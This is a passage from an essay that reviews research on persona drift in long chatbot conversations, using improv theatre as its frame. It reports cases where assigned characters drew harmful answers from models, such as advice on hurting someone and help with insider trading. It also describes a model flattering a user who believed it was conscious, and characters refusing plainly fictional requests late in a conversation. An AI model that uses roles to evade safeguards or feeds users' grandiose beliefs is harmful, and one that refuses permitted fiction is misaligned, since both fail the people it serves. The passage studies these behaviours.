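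The bliss pattern passes only part of the three-part test. A reader could describe the game from the first few messages as "two AIs marvel at their own existence", and the talk of cosmic unity is a stronger version of it. Each copy also builds on the other's messages, at least at first. Hardly anyone answers a message with nothing, so an improviser might even argue that the first silence is a stronger move, like the guitarist's refusal to let anyone look at his guitar. But the tenth silence is no stronger than the first and gives the partner nothing new to use.

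A conversation between Grok and Claude Sonnet in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* comes closer to a proper game. Sonnet asked Grok to describe a colour nobody had ever seen. Grok invented "synchroil", the colour of two AIs recognising each other. They wrote a covenant to honour it, held a ceremony, and composed a message meant to pass the obligation on to any other AI that read it. Each step followed from treating the colour as real and important, and both models contributed.

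Then Sonnet wrote that the two models were repeating and amplifying their own outputs, and suggested stopping before the idea wore out. That might have been a good place to end the scene. Grok agreed to stop, but the experiment continued, and the models kept sending each other a wave emoji between two black squares, sometimes adding that synchroil was resting.

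## Long role-play experiments: characters that fade

In most experiments on long role-play, the assigned character weakens as the conversation goes on, and the replies come to resemble those of the default assistant. A chatbot asked to play a surly innkeeper, for example, would tend to become less surly rather than more outrageous.

### Eight rounds of French

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this fading in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message each per round. Each copy had a different instruction. For example, one had to be very happy and the other had to reply in French.

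To check whether the second copy still followed its instruction in round five, the researchers went back to that point and replaced its partner's message with a test question, such as what it does in London as a tourist. A program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 instructions with tests like this. Only some described a character, while others set a format or supplied facts to remember.

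In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the one given only to its partner.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Before producing a token, the model assigns a weight to every token already in the context. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with more weight have more influence on what comes next. The researchers added up the weights on the instruction and found that the total stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next, which they call attention decay. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the total would have shrunk smoothly, no matter who was writing.

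They then tried to increase the instruction's share of attention. Their method, split-softmax, raises this share, π, to the power of k, where k is between 0 and 1. With a k of 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the rest of the context gets less. The tested copy kept to its instruction better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the instruction before the partner's messages involved a similar trade-off. It worked better than split-softmax late in a conversation and less well at the start.

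This shows that more attention to an instruction helps a model follow it, but not that losing attention caused the drift, which Li and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The models are also old now, and eight rounds is a short role-play.

### Gaston after a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer conversations. Seven newer models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and the vampire Lestat. Each conversation ran for over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large public collection of chatbot logs.

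The researchers used two kinds of conversation. In one, the questions were about the character, such as what his favourite book was. In the other, they were ordinary requests people had made of chatbots, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and asked a set of test questions at each point.

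Another language model rated how well each reply matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stayed in character. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user asked for recipes and travel plans. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers they gave with no character assigned.

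The wording also became more like the default model's. At the start, Gemini 2.5 Flash playing Gaston used words like "Magnificent", while the same model without a character was more likely to begin with "As an AI". By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer such patterns distinguishing the character from the default. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

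The character descriptions were still in the context, because even the longest conversations fitted easily within the models' limits. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think that a description at the top of the context may have less influence as more text follows it, which is close to what Li and colleagues proposed. Ko and Geiping discuss a related idea, that attractor states and persona drift both involve a model falling back on the manner its training reinforced most.

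Fading had mixed effects on safety. At first the characters answered more harmful questions than the default assistant, but they refused more of them later. Lestat initially gave advice on hurting someone but refused after 102 rounds. Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series, initially helped with staging a massacre for a TV show but also refused after 102 rounds, even though the request was plainly for fiction.

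OpenAI, by contrast, has warned that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations. The two findings are compatible because a default assistant starts with its safeguards in place and can lose them, whereas Lestat started with fewer and moved towards the default.

But the design made heightening almost impossible, because the researchers fixed the user's questions in advance and asked every character the same ones in shuffled order. If Gaston boasted about his strength, the user's next question didn't build on the boast. An improvised character would probably fade too if the other performer ignored every line. So these results show that characters fade when the user doesn't play along, but not what happens when the user does.

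A character's oddest features may be especially hard for a model to keep. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. They argue that over a long context, a model loses the surprising opinion and answers as a typical activist would. In improvisers' terms, the scene would keep its base reality but lose the unusual thing to heighten. Their figures are better evidence that small models struggle to match individual opinions even without a conversation. Given only a real survey respondent's background, the three models they tested picked that person's answer less than 30% of the time.

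### How the Assistant Axis works

The default assistant that remains when a character fades is itself a persona, and a model can drift away from it too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Lu and colleagues used them to find a direction that separates the assistant from other characters:

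1. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different descriptions of each role. That gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another model checked which answers really expressed the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one list of numbers for each role.
3. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
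4. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position on the axis, its projection, shows how assistant-like the model's activations were while it wrote the reply.

When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differed from one another, without singling out the assistant, they found a similar direction. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. This gave the researchers good reason to think the direction matters.

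They also pushed the activations along the axis. When Qwen played a debugger and someone asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed it away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they pushed it further, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to the god of the code. Very strong pushes often produced this mystical or theatrical style.

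### Which conversations drifted

Lu and colleagues then measured positions over whole conversations. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing help, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion of AI. A stronger model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. The tested model had no assigned character.

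Coding and writing conversations drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved well away from that range in all three models, whichever model played the user.

To find out why, the researchers compared 15,000 user messages with the replies that followed. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written, though that message depends on the conversation so far.

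The model stayed near the assistant end when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or practical advice. It moved away when they described painful feelings, pressed it to reflect on its own workings or demanded to know what its experience was like. Such messages are common in therapy and philosophy conversations, and Roose's conversation with Bing also contained many of them, at least once he asked about its shadow self.

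This also helps explain Gaston. Lu and colleagues measured drift away from the assistant, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured drift towards it, but in both studies practical requests moved the model towards the assistant. In one of Lu's example conversations, the user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant, while requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, Qwen refused the next harmful request about half the time, although it had answered the earlier ones.

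### Whether fiction causes the drift

In the writing conversations, users could ask for help for 15 turns without moving the model far, which is evidence against the simple view that fiction is to blame when a chatbot behaves strangely. Editing kept the model near the assistant end, but requests for a particular authorial voice moved it away. For example, one user wanted a text to be rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism.

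It seems to matter whether the model is writing about a character or speaking as one. If a user asks for a paragraph in which an innkeeper turns away a sailor, the model can write it and then discuss the punctuation in its own voice. In role-play, the user addresses the innkeeper directly, and the model has to give every reply as the innkeeper.

This is only a partial answer, since help with writing includes a lot besides fiction and none of the four subjects was role-play. The axis also can't show whether role-play causes drift, because Lu and colleagues built it by contrasting the assistant with characters. A model playing an innkeeper may be far from the assistant end just because it is playing the part well.

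In another experiment, the researchers tested whether that distance is linked to harmful answers. They gave a model one of 275 roles, then asked it something harmless followed by something harmful. Models that were further from the assistant after the first answer tended to give more harmful second answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

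A conversation can also drift without anyone asking for a story. In one of Lu's case studies, a simulated user told Qwen that it was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept pressing. By the time the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen wrote that they were "touching the edges of something real", and later it called them a pioneer. This resembles Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. The claims got bigger as the model moved away from the assistant, so drift and something like heightening can happen together, although the axis measures only the drift.

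### Limiting how far a model can move

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the movement while the model was running. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If a token's activations fall below it, the software moves them back up to the minimum, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The formula is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on that axis, and τ is the minimum position. For example, if v has length 1 and τ is 10, then at position 6 the smaller of −4 and 0 is −4, so the formula adds 4v and the position becomes 10. At position 13, the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

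The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's typical position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This limit cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a character to obtain them. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall.

They also replayed the case studies with the cap on and the user's messages unchanged. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who thought it was conscious. It still supported a distressed user who was withdrawing from everyone else, but suggested contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but a real user would have answered the capped replies differently, perhaps by arguing harder or by leaving. The users were also simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

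A cap could make role-play worse, and none of the four tests would have detected that. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the role in the insider-trading example, but it refused the requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is a good result when the requests are real, but if the user were writing a crime story, the crooked broker would be acting out of character.

### Reminders during a conversation

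Most people who run a role-play can't change a model's activations, but they can remind it of the character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The character was a student with moderate or severe symptoms of ADHD, telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every fourth turn, four language models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, such as distractibility, for a total score between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last, so the student had lost most of the symptoms by the end.

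The researchers tried three kinds of reminder. The short one was two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. The full one repeated the whole character description. For the specific one, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first check, symptom by symptom, and wrote a few sentences on what to correct. The short and full reminders came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from the first check. The specific reminder came only when the score had moved that far.

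| Reminder | Timing | Score, first to last check | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Short | Fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Short | After drift | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Full | Fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Full | After drift | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific | After drift | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second check, when reminders could begin to have an effect. The student had already faded considerably by then, which is why the character's final score was well below its starting score even with the specific reminder.

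Reminders triggered by drift had no clear advantage over reminders on a fixed schedule. The character had already faded by the time the score moved far enough to trigger a reminder, and these reminders were no less frequent than the scheduled ones. The full description did somewhat better than the short reminder overall, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable for moderate or severe symptoms separately.

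The benefit also wore off quickly. The software showed each reminder to the model for one reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, the score held roughly steady over stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over those that didn't. The steep early decline inflates this difference a little, because it falls in the stretches without reminders.

An improv coach sometimes calls out instructions during a scene, and the performers follow them without stopping. "Remember your character" is a weak instruction, because performers who have lost the character may not know what they have stopped doing. The full reminder is like reading the character's description aloud from the side of the stage. The specific reminder is closer to what a good coach would say, such as "You haven't interrupted her once," which tells the performer what to do in the next line.

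A performer who hears this can keep interrupting for the rest of the scene, but the model lost the instruction after one reply and had only its own last message to continue from. Coaches also judge whether the scene is any good, whereas the model that wrote the specific reminders was used to restore a score. Leins and colleagues admit that they used the same 18 symptoms to write the corrections and to measure the result, so some of the 87% may come from fitting the corrections to the measure.

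The target was the student's character at the first check, so if that was already a caricature, the reminders would have preserved it. Leins and colleagues warn that a stable character isn't necessarily an authentic one. Their reminders also did the opposite of resting the game, since they brought back the student's unusual traits when the conversation had settled into ordinary chat.

### Fading, changing and exaggerating

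Persona drift covers at least three outcomes. The surly innkeeper has faded if he ends up offering the sailor a numbered list. He has turned into a second sailor if he starts talking about a ship he once lost. He has become an exaggeration of his surly self if he begins charging guests to look at the fire.

The student with ADHD is a clear example of fading. Li's French speaker began to change, because it took on its partner's instruction as it lost its own. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) describe "echoing", in which one chatbot gradually mirrors the other's language and stance.

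To fix this, they changed how the software stores the conversation. It now records who wrote each message and, before each reply, relabels every message as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to write. In conversations of up to 20 messages, this reduced persona drift, and human checkers found no echoing. Microsoft's tags for Bing addressed a similar confusion about who had said what.

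Good examples of exaggeration are harder to find. *PsyPlay* (2025), a study of chatbots with assigned personalities, comes closest with a mildly agreeable character called Larry. He moves gradually from discussing a practical problem to discussing both partners' emotional health, so his warmth becomes more obvious with each turn. But he may only be getting more chances to show it. In the same study, a nervous character called Edward becomes calm and positive after talking to a conscientious partner, so a longer conversation can make a character's traits either more or less apparent.

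Only exaggeration can pass the three-part test for heightening, because a fading character's moves get weaker and a character who turns into someone else drops the pattern. The partner also has to build on the exaggeration. For example, the two characters have a game if the sailor responds to being charged for looking at the fire by offering to pay half and close one eye.

Many measures of drift don't distinguish between these outcomes. Luo and Laban ask a chatbot the same questions about its character before and during a conversation, and calculate how much the answers have changed. A rude innkeeper who became polite could get the same score as one who became twice as rude. The Assistant Axis distinguishes moving towards the assistant from moving away, but a character who moves away may be turning into someone else or becoming more like himself.

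No study seems to have focused on tracking how exaggerated a character's trait becomes from turn to turn. Chu and colleagues score exaggeration to check that a persona hasn't become a caricature of its demographic group. The symptom score in the reminder experiment is closer to such a measure, because it can rise or fall and the researchers took it every four turns. The student started at about half the maximum score, so the symptoms had plenty of room to get worse, but on average they got milder in every condition.

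That is fairly good evidence that a chatbot doesn't exaggerate a character by default. But the researchers had told the friend to listen, ask short questions and keep to lectures, group work and homework. If the student had mentioned losing a homework folder, this friend would have asked how that felt, while an improviser might have exaggerated the problem by implying that the student had already lost six others.
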